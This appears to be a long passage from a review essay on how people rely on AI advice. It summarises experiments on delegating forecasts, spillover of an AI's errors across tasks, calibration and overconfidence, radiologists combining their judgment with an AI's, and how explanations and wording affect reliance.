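Participants in the experiment played a farmer who forecasts how much water two invented crops need, given the hours of sunshine, temperature and wind speed. The researchers told them that for the first crop, Meemmaseed, temperature made no difference and wind speed mattered a lot. For the second, Vussanut, participants got no hint and had to work out a rule from examples. Their forecasts in the paid rounds were off by about 8 to 9 points for Meemmaseed and 12 to 14 for Vussanut.

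Participants first studied 20 past rounds for each crop, which showed the AI's forecast, the true figure and the AI's error. They then made 10 practice forecasts for each crop and saw how they and the AI had done. In the 10 paid rounds, they made their own forecasts and decided for each crop, without seeing the AI's forecast, whether to use it instead. They got no feedback in these rounds, and their bonus depended on their accuracy in one randomly chosen round.

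There were three versions of the AI:

- One used the correct formula for both crops. It typically missed by 2 to 3 points, because each crop's need also varied by chance.
- One used the correct formula for Meemmaseed but made additional errors on Vussanut. Its expertise overlapped with the participants'.
- One used the correct formula for Vussanut but made additional errors on Meemmaseed. Its expertise was complementary to theirs.

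The additional errors were large enough that the average participant outperformed the AI on that crop. Where the AI used the correct formula, it outperformed almost everyone, even on Meemmaseed, so participants should have always delegated those forecasts.

The researchers combined each version with two kinds of chance variation, making six conditions of about 100 people each. With *steady* variation, the crop's need differed from the formula by up to 5 points in every round. With *rare* variation, it matched the formula in 80% of rounds but could differ by up to 27 points in the others. The AI's additional errors followed the opposite pattern. They were large (24 or 30 points) and occurred in half the rounds under steady variation, but were moderate (10 to 17 points) and occurred in every round under rare variation.

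The table shows how often participants delegated a crop for which the AI used the correct formula.

| Crop and chance variation | AI also good on the other crop | AI bad on the other crop |
|---|---|---|
| Meemmaseed, steady | 46% | 35% |
| Meemmaseed, rare | 52% | 41% |
| Vussanut, steady | 78% | 73% |
| Vussanut, rare | 71% | 82% |

On Meemmaseed, their stronger crop, participants delegated 11 percentage points less when the AI was bad at forecasting Vussanut. If people judged the AI separately on each crop, the two columns would be the same. The evidence is weaker for rare variation than for steady variation. For rare variation, a simple comparison of averages gave a significant difference (*p* = 0.038), but a regression that corrected for multiple tests did so only after the researchers controlled for numeracy and attitudes to risk.

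The drop in delegation reduced participants' accuracy less than their general reluctance to delegate did. Under steady variation, the Meemmaseed forecasts participants made themselves were on average 5 to 6 points less accurate than the AI's. If these were typical of their work, delegating 11% fewer Meemmaseed forecasts added about 0.6 points to their average error. Participants whose AI was good at both crops still made 54% of their Meemmaseed forecasts themselves, which added almost 3 points.

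### Errors that increased delegation

The Vussanut results bear more directly on complementary expertise, because they show whether people stop delegating to an AI where they need it after seeing it fail at something they can do. Under steady variation, delegation fell from 78% to 73%, but the difference was not significant. Under rare variation, it rose significantly, from 71% to 82%. Erlei and colleagues had not expected errors on one crop to increase delegation of the other.

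A likely reason is the contrast between the AI's performance on the two crops. Under rare variation, the complementary AI was exactly right about Vussanut in 80% of rounds and wrong about Meemmaseed in nearly all of them, so participants could easily see what it was good at. Under steady variation, the difference was harder to see because the AI was always slightly off on Vussanut and close to correct on Meemmaseed half the time. The rise could also have occurred because participants wanted to keep some of the work for themselves and could keep the crop the AI was bad at. If so, they should also have delegated more Meemmaseed when the AI failed on Vussanut, but they delegated less.

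Participants' ratings also help explain why trust need not rise with reliance. They rated their confidence in the AI's forecasts for each crop and, separately, their trust in the AI in general. Under rare variation, those with the complementary AI had more confidence in its Vussanut forecasts than those whose AI was good at both crops, but rated it less trustworthy and reliable overall. Their delegation of Vussanut forecasts was in line with their confidence in those forecasts. This supports the explanation that trust questionnaires fail to detect changes in reliance because they measure trust in the AI as a whole.

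The type of error had a less consistent effect. When the AI was good at both crops, the kind of chance variation did not significantly affect delegation in the basic analysis, but with controls for numeracy and risk attitudes, participants delegated Vussanut slightly less under rare variation. They were also more confident in their own Vussanut forecasts in that condition, perhaps because most rounds contained no noise to obscure the rule, even though those forecasts were less accurate.

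Participants also delegated less on the crop where the AI made additional errors, as they should have. On Meemmaseed, they reacted more strongly to moderate errors in every round than to large errors in half the rounds. On Vussanut, the type of error made no clear difference.

### Was the AI's failure useful evidence?

The researchers told participants only that the AI had no information beyond the three weather figures. Someone who saw it fail badly on Vussanut might reasonably have concluded that the software was unreliable and could fail on Meemmaseed too. In that case, the AI's errors on task B were evidence about its performance on task A, and delegating less would not have been a mistake.

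However, participants had also seen 30 rounds of the AI's work on Meemmaseed. Under steady variation, the AI would have needed to miss by 24 points in about 27% of rounds to be less accurate than the average participant. An AI that missed that often would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through 30 rounds without such an error. Participants couldn't rule out occasional failures, but even if one forecast in ten had been off by 24 points, the AI's average error would have been under 5 points, compared with about 8 for the participants.

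Participants' beliefs about the AI explain the drop in delegation better under steady variation than under rare variation. Under steady variation, participants whose AI failed on Vussanut were less confident in its Meemmaseed forecasts and estimated that these had a smaller advantage over their own, so they had drawn conclusions about one crop from the AI's errors on the other. Under rare variation, their confidence and estimates for Meemmaseed did not change significantly, yet they still delegated it less. Erlei and colleagues take this to mean that people can judge the AI's accuracy on each crop separately and still let its errors on one affect whether they delegate the other. Such behavior would be hard to defend as learning from evidence. However, a modest change in beliefs could have gone undetected in a group of 100, and the drop in delegation is also less certain under rare variation.

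The design rules out several other explanations. The researchers randomly assigned participants to conditions, and the AI used the same formula for the crop in question whether or not it failed on the other. Participants decided without seeing the forecast, so they couldn't react to it, and a bad result in one paid round couldn't affect the next.

Participants in Erlei and colleagues' study may have confused the two crops. Both tasks used the same three inputs, the same kind of answer and the same screen, and the researchers acknowledge that some participants may have judged how well the AI predicts irrigation overall. Someone who uses an AI for X-rays and for scheduling would be less likely to mix up its records on the two tasks. Participants also had a hint instead of real expertise, and a farmer with years of experience with one crop might react differently.

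### From forecasts to labels

Errors in a familiar domain could damage reliance more when the task is classification than when it is numerical forecasting. A forecast of water needs that misses by 3 points is nearly as good as a perfect one, but a label is usually right or wrong, so a person who knows birds can recognise an AI's mistake at once, without comparing averages.

Pareek and colleagues tested this with 300 people, half of whom classified shapes and half animals. Each task mixed familiar items, such as rectangles or cats, with unfamiliar ones that participants could not name, such as invented shapes or the markhor, a wild goat. For each item, participants saw the AI's label and said whether they thought it was accurate. The AI was accurate in the first phase, inaccurate in the second and accurate again in the third. In both tasks, when the AI began to mislabel familiar items, participants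 also agreed with it less on unfamiliar ones.

Spillover therefore occurs in classification too, but this experiment doesn't show a violation of choice independence, because participants received no feedback and the AI's performance on cats and rectangles was their only evidence about its accuracy on everything else.

This way of judging an AI gives the wrong answer when expertise is complementary, even if it is reasonable. Suppose the person in the example gets no feedback on mushrooms and judges both assistants by their bird labels, which she can check fairly well. She will prefer the overlapping AI's mushroom labels because it gets 90% of birds right, while the complementary AI gets 50%. But the overlapping AI is right on only 50% of mushrooms, and the complementary AI is right on 90%. An AI's accuracy where she is strong is a useful guide to its accuracy elsewhere only if the two are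 high or low together, which isn't the case for a complementary AI.

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study did get feedback on the shapes they didn't know, and they relied more on the AI as its expertise became more complementary to theirs. People may therefore need to see how well an AI performs in their weak domain before they can disregard its errors in their strong one. An experiment could test this by giving feedback to only half of its participants.

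Pareek and colleagues also varied the message the AI displayed between the second and third phases, but kept its accuracy the same for everyone. A notice that the AI's model had been updated raised trust above its original level. An apology was the next most effective message, followed by a promise to do better. Denying responsibility did worse than displaying nothing. An update gives people a reason to think that the old errors are no longer evidence about the AI. But accuracy recovered in every group, so the experiment can't show whether the notice would have raised trust if the AI had kept making mistakes.

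### How people generalise about language models

A large language model answers questions on thousands of subjects, so nobody can track its accuracy on each one. People have to guess how it will do on other questions from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule they use the human generalisation function. It takes one question and the model's answer to it, and returns how likely a person thinks the model is to answer a second question correctly.

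To estimate the function, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of tests on subjects including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 examples.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. This is some evidence that they keep domains apart, but they saw only a single answer, which is much weaker evidence than the 30 rounds that Erlei and colleagues' participants saw. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs likely to produce a change, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when one would occur. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT rated the first as more likely to do so about 81% of the time.

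According to BERT's predictions, people are more likely to revise their estimate after a model gives a wrong answer (46%) than after it gives a right one (32%). A wrong answer in chemistry changes what they expect on metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy doesn't change what they expect on arithmetic. Difficulty also matters. People expect less of a model on advanced chemistry if it gets a simple question about colours wrong, but they draw no conclusion about advanced chemistry if it gets the simple question right.

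This reasoning works for people, because someone who fails at an easy task usually can't do the harder one. Language models often fail at easy tasks but succeed at harder ones. Vafa and colleagues found that Llama-2, a 2023 model, could work out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It could also answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy but misjudged a simple moral scenario.

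A more capable model can therefore be less useful. In one of their examples, the first model can do only arithmetic, and the second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic. She assumes the second can do all mathematics and gives it single-variable problems, which it gets wrong, so a smaller share of the answers she gets from it is correct.

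The researchers looked for this effect in eight models by comparing people's predicted expectations with the models' actual answers. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who requires 99% confidence, because a wrong answer would be 99 times as bad for her as missing a right one, GPT-4 scored lowest, but all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. The models are also long out of date, and people's expectations may have changed with experience, as the researchers anticipated.

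Later experiments followed people as they used an AI for one task and then another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people did three tasks with the same simulated assistant. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Each task had ten items. For each item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right on the next item.

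People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider any such carryover irrational because they think people should start afresh with each task. That standard is too strict, since the assistant was the same and participants had not yet seen it do the new task. Part of the link may reflect personality, because people who trust automation in general would give high estimates throughout. The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task is a cleaner test because the order of tasks was random. It predicted people's starting estimates in the next task, but not after the researchers controlled for what participants had come to believe about the AI.

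The effect on behaviour was probably modest. Someone who leaves one task thinking the AI is right 80% of the time would start the next with an estimate about 12 points higher than someone who leaves thinking it is right 40% of the time. Given how strongly estimates predicted delegation in this experiment, that difference would lead a person who otherwise delegates half the time to delegate about 55% of the time. But a mistaken impression may last, because after each result participants adjusted their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires.

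Spillover can also occur between systems. Biswas and colleagues describe research by Richardson and colleagues in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

An experiment with a real language model also found spillover between languages. In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) asked bilingual professional writers to compose advertisements for a wildlife charity in English and Spanish. The writers had an assistant that ran on a small version of Llama 3.1, which was worse at following instructions and writing persuasively in Spanish. Writers who began in Spanish later used the assistant less for English than writers who began in English did.

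Practice could account for some of this difference, since the second group wrote their English advertisement first. A writer who has already written one advertisement has ideas to reuse and may need less help with the next. But practice should also have led those who began in English to use the Spanish assistant less, and there was moderate evidence that they used it more. Only 16 writers worked in each order, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In a second experiment, readers' donations to the charity did not depend on the order in which the writers worked.

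## How does a person's view of their own competence affect deference?

Under the deference rule, a person compares the AI's accuracy with their own. They can judge the AI's accuracy correctly and still defer in the wrong cases because they misjudge their own.

If the person in the example overrates herself on mushrooms, where she is right only half the time, she may keep her own labels instead of the AI's, which is underreliance. If she underrates herself on birds, she may take the AI's labels for birds too, which is overreliance. Either mistake would lower her score with the complementary AI from 90% to 70%.

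Misjudging one's own accuracy does harm only if it changes whether the person or the AI seems more accurate. If a person identifying 50 mushrooms believes she is right on 80% of them, she greatly overestimates herself but still defers to an AI that is right on 90%. With an AI that is right on 60%, she would keep her own answers, but would get only 5 more mushrooms wrong than if she had deferred. A person can therefore overestimate herself by more and still defer when the AI is more accurate, but overruling that AI adds more errors.

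An experimenter who sees underreliance can't tell from behaviour alone whether a participant overrates herself or underrates the AI. These errors need different remedies, because showing her the AI's record won't help if she thinks her own is better.

### People who overrate their skill

*Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Gaole He, 2025) reports a study, conducted with Kuiper and Gadiraju, of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate it. Participants worked on logical-reasoning problems with advice from an AI. Those who overestimated their performance tended to rely on the AI too little. The researchers also designed a tutorial to help people judge their own skill.

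He concludes that misjudging one's own competence can cause underreliance and misjudging the AI's can cause overreliance. The deference rule doesn't require this pairing, because underrating oneself leads to overreliance and underrating the AI leads to underreliance. The pairing would arise if people overrate both themselves and the AI more often than they underrate them.

Overestimation is hard to separate from low skill in a short test. Overestimation is the gap between the score a person expects and the score they get, so someone who has an unlucky run appears less skilled and more overconfident than they are. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by testing each person on many items and measuring self-knowledge on different items from those used to measure the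 AI's benefit.

In one study, 732 people in the United States looked at photographs of 160 faces and estimated how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI's estimate, given as a percentage, was shown to 493 of them for half of the faces and never to the other 239. The researchers told the first group that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best people. It did better than about 94% of people working alone. Participants did not learn the correct answers during the study.

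The researchers measured calibration by the gap between each person's average confidence and their accuracy on the faces they judged alone, with a smaller gap meaning better calibration. About 80% of people were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained a further 1.4 points, about 20% of the average benefit. The table shows the gains implied by the published estimates for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

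| Gain in accuracy from the AI | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| High ability | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most from the AI's help. Even so, 68% of all the people who had that help would have done better by copying the AI every time.

More confident people made more mistakes on faces that the AI judged correctly, while less confident people made more mistakes on faces that it got wrong.

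Overconfidence could produce the first kind of mistake. Suppose a participant is right 65% of the time but feels 90% sure that a face is over 21, while the AI gives an 80% chance that it is under 21. She compares odds of 9 to 1 for her answer with 4 to 1 for the AI's, so she keeps hers. Odds based on her record would be only about 1.9 to 1, and she would have switched.

Caplin and colleagues randomly assigned the AI but could not assign calibration, meaning how well people judge their own competence. Calibration did not predict accuracy among people who never saw the AI, as it should have if well-calibrated people were simply more careful. The researchers make a stronger assumption, that training people to judge themselves better would bring the same benefit, when they estimate how perfect calibration would affect inequality. The AI narrowed the gap between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles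 of accuracy from 5.8 to 3.9 points, and they estimate that perfect calibration would narrow it to 2.3.

Their measure also gives each person a single figure for the whole task, but to benefit from complementary expertise, people need to know how accurate they are on each kind of case. The person in the example is right on 70% of photographs overall. If she believes she is right on 70% of birds and 70% of mushrooms, she counts as perfectly calibrated on this measure. If she then works with an AI that is right on 80% of birds and 60% of mushrooms, she will defer on birds, where she is more accurate than the AI, and keep her own answers on mushrooms, where she is less accurate. She will score 65%, compared with 70% without the AI.

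### How firm is a stated confidence?

Being very confident in one answer is also different from having a settled belief that one is good at the task. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) used a similar face task with 377 people. They stated a probability, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and then stated a new probability. They revised their answers most when the verdict contradicted an initial probability close to 0% or 100%.

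Bayes' rule predicts the opposite. Suppose the AI gives the verdict "under 21" four times as often for people under 21 as for people over 21. After that verdict, someone who was 50% sure that a person was over 21 should drop by 30 points, to 20%, while someone who was 95% sure should drop by only 12, to 83%. The participants' large shifts suggest that many who put the slider near the end were less sure than their answers indicated.

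This is consistent with the finding that overconfident people use an AI badly. Caplin and colleagues counted answers, and someone whose confidence drops from 95% to 70% still gives the same answer despite the large change.

### Near-optimal reliance on noisy pictures

People relied on an AI much better in an experiment reported in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022). The 132 participants sorted 256 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. An AI helped with 192 of the pictures, showing its confidence in each category as a shade of green. One third of participants had an AI that was less accurate than people, one third had one that was about as accurate, and one third had a more accurate one. Participants saw the correct answer after every picture.

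All three groups did better with the AI than without it, and the group with the weakest AI also did better than that AI alone. People in each group came close to the accuracy of a perfect chooser, even on pictures where they reported low confidence. On those pictures, they were more accurate than they would have been by always copying the AI.

The low-confidence result doesn't establish how people behave when they are unsure of themselves before they get advice. The AI's answer was on the screen from the start, and participants stated their confidence as they submitted their final answer, by choosing one of three buttons. Someone who had no idea what a picture showed could see the AI confidently choose "bear", recognise the bear, and submit "bear" with high confidence. The answers left in the low-confidence group would therefore tend to be those where the AI hadn't helped. Consistent with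 this, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found that the AI was often wrong on these pictures.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three reasons for the overall accuracy: people are experts at recognising everyday objects and know how good they are at it; being asked for their confidence made them think carefully; and the feedback taught them what the AI could do.

The first and third reasons explain much of the difference between this study and the others. A person looking at a badly distorted picture can tell that she can't make it out, but a person judging the age of a 19-year-old who looks 24 has no sign that she is wrong. The participants who judged pictures also had 256 correct answers from which to learn about their own accuracy and the AI's, while those who judged faces had none. Because the feedback covered both, we can't tell whether it did more to improve participants' estimates of themselves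 or of the AI.

Advice about the pictures was also easier to check. If the AI suggests "bear", a person can look for the ears and the snout, but the suggestion that a face is probably under 21 gives her little to look for.

The studies also made different comparisons. Caplin and colleagues compared people with one another, while Tejeda Lemus and colleagues compared group averages with a limit, which a group can come close to even if its overconfident members fall short. Giving half of the participants in the face task feedback would test how much of the difference in results is due to feedback. Caplin and colleagues cite evidence that training can improve calibration, sometimes in less than an hour.

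### Radiologists who knew things the AI did not

Experts may know their own strengths better than people recruited online. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how 227 professional radiologists used an AI's advice on the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-rays and, depending on the experimental condition, also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probability for each abnormality, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

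The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and was never given a patient's history, so the radiologists had information that it lacked, as in the house-price experiment. Most of the abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Combining its predictions with the radiologists' in the best possible way would have been more accurate still. Yet the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, while the clinical history reduced their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%.

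Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own about 18% closer to the AI's, but the gains and losses in performance roughly cancelled out. Confident predictions that an abnormality was absent helped the radiologists, while uncertain predictions made their performance worse. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the performance of those who were already confident that no abnormality was present.

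A reader who combined evidence correctly would not lose accuracy from an uncertain prediction, because she could give it as little weight as it deserved. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for errors in how the radiologists combined the two sources. They described a radiologist's final odds that an abnormality is present as

final odds = (*L*)^*b* × (own odds)^*d*.

Here *L* is the strength of the AI's evidence, measured as how many times more likely its prediction is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has *b* = *d* = 1 and calculates *L* given what she has already seen.

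The researchers estimated the weights from the parts of the experiment in which each radiologist read the same patient's X-ray with and without the AI. In one part, at least two weeks passed between readings of the same patient. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight (*b* = 0.26) than their own (*d* = 0.88), which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. The model also implied that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This second error is called *signal dependence neglect*.

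### The two errors in numbers

If 20% of patients have an abnormality, the odds for a random patient are 1 to 4. A radiologist who examines an X-ray and puts the probability at 50% has odds of 1 to 1. Her odds are the same for any value of *d*, so only the AI's evidence can change them.

Suppose first that the AI says 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and that its evidence is separate from hers. Dividing its odds by the odds for a random patient gives *L* = 0.21, so she should lower her estimate to 17%. With *b* = 0.26, she applies a factor of 0.67 instead of 0.21 and lowers her estimate only to 40%.

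Now suppose the AI estimates a 40% chance of disease, based on the same shadow on the lung that led her to estimate 50%. Because 40% is twice the rate for a random patient, it looks like further evidence of disease, and treating it as new evidence gives *L* = 2.67.

To interpret the AI's figure, she would have to consider patients with similar X-rays. Of 100 patients to whom she gives a 50% chance of having the abnormality, 50 have it. Suppose the AI gives a figure of 40% for 12 of these 50 and for 16 of the 50 healthy patients, because it usually gives a higher figure when such a shadow means disease. Then 12 of the 28 patients with a figure of 40%, or 43%, have the abnormality. She therefore becomes more worried when she should become slightly less so.

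| AI's prediction | Correct estimate | Treated as new evidence, at full weight | Treated as new evidence, with *b* = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, from separate evidence | 17% | 17% | 40% |
| 40%, from the same shadow | 43% | 73% | 56% |

Underweighting alone never makes a decision worse, because the radiologist moves towards the correct estimate and stops short of it, but double counting can push her in the wrong direction. The second row also shows a problem with correcting underweighting by persuading radiologists to trust the AI more. If the radiologist still counted the shadow twice, she would end up at 73% instead of 56%.

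Agarwal and colleagues' model predicted that, in about a quarter of assessments, a radiologist who treated the evidence as new would move in the right direction without overshooting. In those assessments, the AI's help reduced the average distance from the specialists' verdict by 9.5 percentage points. In the rest, where she might overshoot or move the wrong way, the AI's help increased it by 3 to 4 points. They conclude that, unless these errors can be corrected, most X-rays are best left to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

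The second error, counting shared evidence twice, is easy to overlook in discussions of self-confidence. A radiologist could know exactly how accurate she and the AI are and still double count a shadow they both relied on, because she can't tell from accuracy figures how much of their evidence is shared. Complementary expertise makes this error less likely when it comes from separate information, but it helps much less when both read the same image with different skill.

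### Did the radiologists overrate themselves?

People might give an AI's advice too little weight because they think too highly of their own ability or too little of the AI's. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had read how CheXpert's performance compared with radiologists' and seen its output for 50 example patients. In a survey at the end, only 16% said that it was inaccurate. A low opinion of the AI is therefore a less likely explanation, but Agarwal and colleagues leave the cause open.

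In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), who also worked on the face study, applied that study's measure of self-knowledge to all 227 radiologists in the same data. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 percentage points more from the AI. The average gain was also 0.5 points under Martin's scoring, which used yes-or-no verdicts on 15 findings instead of distances on the two main ones.

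This agrees with the face study, but the evidence is fragile. The association was statistically significant in the main analysis (*p* = 0.026) but not in several others. It was also not significant when he compared confidence with accuracy separately in ten bands of confidence, which is a stricter test of whether people know when they are likely to be right.

Expert training does not guarantee that people can judge their own accuracy. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), only 2 of 11 radiologists working alone did well on two measures of how closely their confidence followed their accuracy. With an AI's support, 8 of the 11 did. AI support may therefore improve both people's answers and their judgment of those answers, though 11 people are too few to be sure.

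CheXpert dates from 2019, and an AI that could also read the clinical history would leave radiologists less to add. More of its evidence would also overlap with theirs, so they would have more opportunity to count the same evidence twice.

### Expertise that people have and expertise they claim

All these studies tested people's skill, while others ask people how expert they are. A test measures how accurate a person is, but people decide whether to defer based on their own estimate of their skill, which is what a self-rating records. A self-declared novice who follows an AI closely may be acting sensibly on a mistaken belief about her own skill.

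*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment on investment advice in which 240 participants ranked three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. An exploratory analysis suggested that participants who rated their own investment expertise lower were more easily swayed.

The researchers chose stocks that were about equally good investments, so no ranking was correct. The result shows who moved towards the AI, but not whether anyone relied on it too much. Someone with no view of her own loses little by adopting another reasonable ranking.

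When the AI tailored its arguments to the participant's values and circumstances, the share of people who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35% to 59%. Reliance again rose without a detectable change in how correct or trustworthy participants rated the AI. As in the face task, strong initial disagreement did not protect people from being moved. Those whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved more towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct.

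### An assistant that is always wrong

The harm of having a low opinion of one's own competence becomes clearer when the advice is false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students answered 30 difficult questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They got 49% right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

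Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a language model OpenAI has since retired. The researchers had instructed it to argue for an assigned answer, even a false one. For some students, the model was right in all of the first four conversations, and for others it was wrong in all four. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table gives the share of students who then adopted its answer.

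| Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student was sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student was sure of and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students were about as likely to follow an assistant that had always been wrong as one that had always been right. With feedback they learned to tell the two apart, but 61% of those who were unsure still gave in to an assistant they had just seen fail four times. The deference rule would predict this for someone who thinks her own answer is worthless. But a source that is wrong every time is worse than a guess, and with only two possible answers, she would have done best to pick the one it argued against.

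More confident students were harder to persuade. In the experiment without feedback, each additional 10 points of initial confidence reduced the odds of adopting the assistant's answer by about 24%, probably in part because confident students knew more. The first conversation was always about a question the student felt sure of. In it, the assistant persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On questions where students were unsure, the assistant was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth, perhaps because they knew too little to test its arguments.

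The last two rows can't separate the effect of confidence from that of knowledge, because the researchers chose questions that students were both sure of and right about. Confidence without knowledge would presumably also make a student resist the assistant, even when it was right.

Jones and colleagues also asked students to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. These ratings came after the conversations, so a student who had just received several corrections in the feedback may have rated herself lower. The 30 opening questions are a better guide to skill. In the first experiment, individual scores ranged from 30% to 67%, so nobody was an expert by that measure.

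Expertise alone may not explain why these students deferred too much and the radiologists too little, because the two studies also presented the AI's advice differently. The radiologists saw a percentage, while the students talked with a fluent assistant that could answer their objections. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a one-line statement of the assistant's answer, the share of students who gave up a correct answer they were sure of fell from 42% to 17%. The novices who judged moles and the beginners in Stall Catchers also saw an AI's verdict without any conversation, and they followed it too little.

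## How can an AI show people what it knows and does not know?

In most experiments where people learned what an AI was good at, they learned from feedback. When people get no feedback, it would help if the AI could show them its strengths directly. Developers can try to do this by adjusting how the AI words its advice, adding explanations, displaying how likely each answer is to be right, or having the AI give no answer where it is weak.

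All of these can change how often a person follows the AI, but a change in how often she follows it may not help her. Suppose the person in the example follows the complementary AI on a share *m* of the mushrooms that only one of them gets right, and on a share *b* of such birds. Her expected score out of 100 is

70 + 20(*m* − *b*).

A display that raises both shares equally therefore leaves her score unchanged. She gains only if it raises *m* more than *b*.

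With the one-sided AI, which is right on 90% of both, the formula is 70 + 20*m*. A display that raised both shares from 50% to 70% would raise her score from 80 to 84 without making her any better at telling the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. So when an AI is much more accurate than its users, an experiment can make a display look informative when it is only persuasive.

### Embracing and distancing language

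In the second study in *Human-AI Teams and Complementary Expertise*, Zhang, Lee and Carter added written explanations to the AI's advice. The explanations used either embracing language, which commits the speaker to a claim, or distancing language, which avoids that commitment. For the false chanterelle, an embracing explanation might be "The thin, forked gills show that this is a false chanterelle." A distancing one might be "The gills look thin and forked, which could suggest a false chanterelle." Both give the same label and mention the same feature.

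Participants agreed with the AI more when it used embracing language and less when it used distancing language. Toyota Research Institute describes using such language as an effective way to communicate expertise, and the researchers suggest that an AI could do this to help people rely on it appropriately.

An AI's wording could show people what it knows and does not know only if the wording tracked the AI's accuracy. Suppose a person follows the complementary AI in 50% of cases, and that embracing language raises this to 70% while distancing language lowers it to 30%.

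| Wording of the AI's advice | Follows it on mushrooms | Follows it on birds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral throughout | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Embracing throughout | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Distancing throughout | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Embracing on mushrooms, distancing on birds | 70% | 30% | 78% |
| Embracing on birds, distancing on mushrooms | 30% | 70% | 62% |

Uniform wording changes how often she agrees with the AI but not her score. Wording that is more confident where the AI is less accurate lowers her score by 8 points. She may notice that the confident bird labels are often wrong and start to discount them, but only if she gets feedback.

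Developers can match the AI's wording to its accuracy only if they know how accurate it is on each kind of photograph. With that information, they could instead tell her that it is right on 90% of mushrooms and 50% of birds. She could compare those figures with what she knows about her own accuracy, which she can't do with a phrase like "could suggest". Wording saves her from having to interpret or remember a percentage, but it may also influence her without her noticing.

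With the overlapping AI, even wording that tracked accuracy perfectly would leave her at 70%, because the two are equally accurate on each kind.

### Explanations

Designers often hope that an explanation will let people notice when an AI is wrong. Fok and Weld argued that this happens only when the explanation lets a person check the answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* noted that in earlier studies where explanations helped, the AI alone was more accurate than the team. In one, people alone recognised deceptive hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together about 75%, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy. The paper therefore tested explanations under conditions in which greater agreement alone would not improve accuracy much.

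The researchers therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The study's 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from the law-school admission test. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set (84%) and 13 of the 20 law-school questions (65%). In pilot tests, unassisted people scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the law-school questions.

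One group of participants saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation, which took one of three forms:

- reasons for the AI's answer only
- reasons for its answer and for the next most likely one
- an *adaptive* explanation, which gave reasons for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

The explanations for the reviews were highlighted words or phrases. Those for the law-school questions were short arguments that the researchers adapted from a preparation book or wrote themselves.

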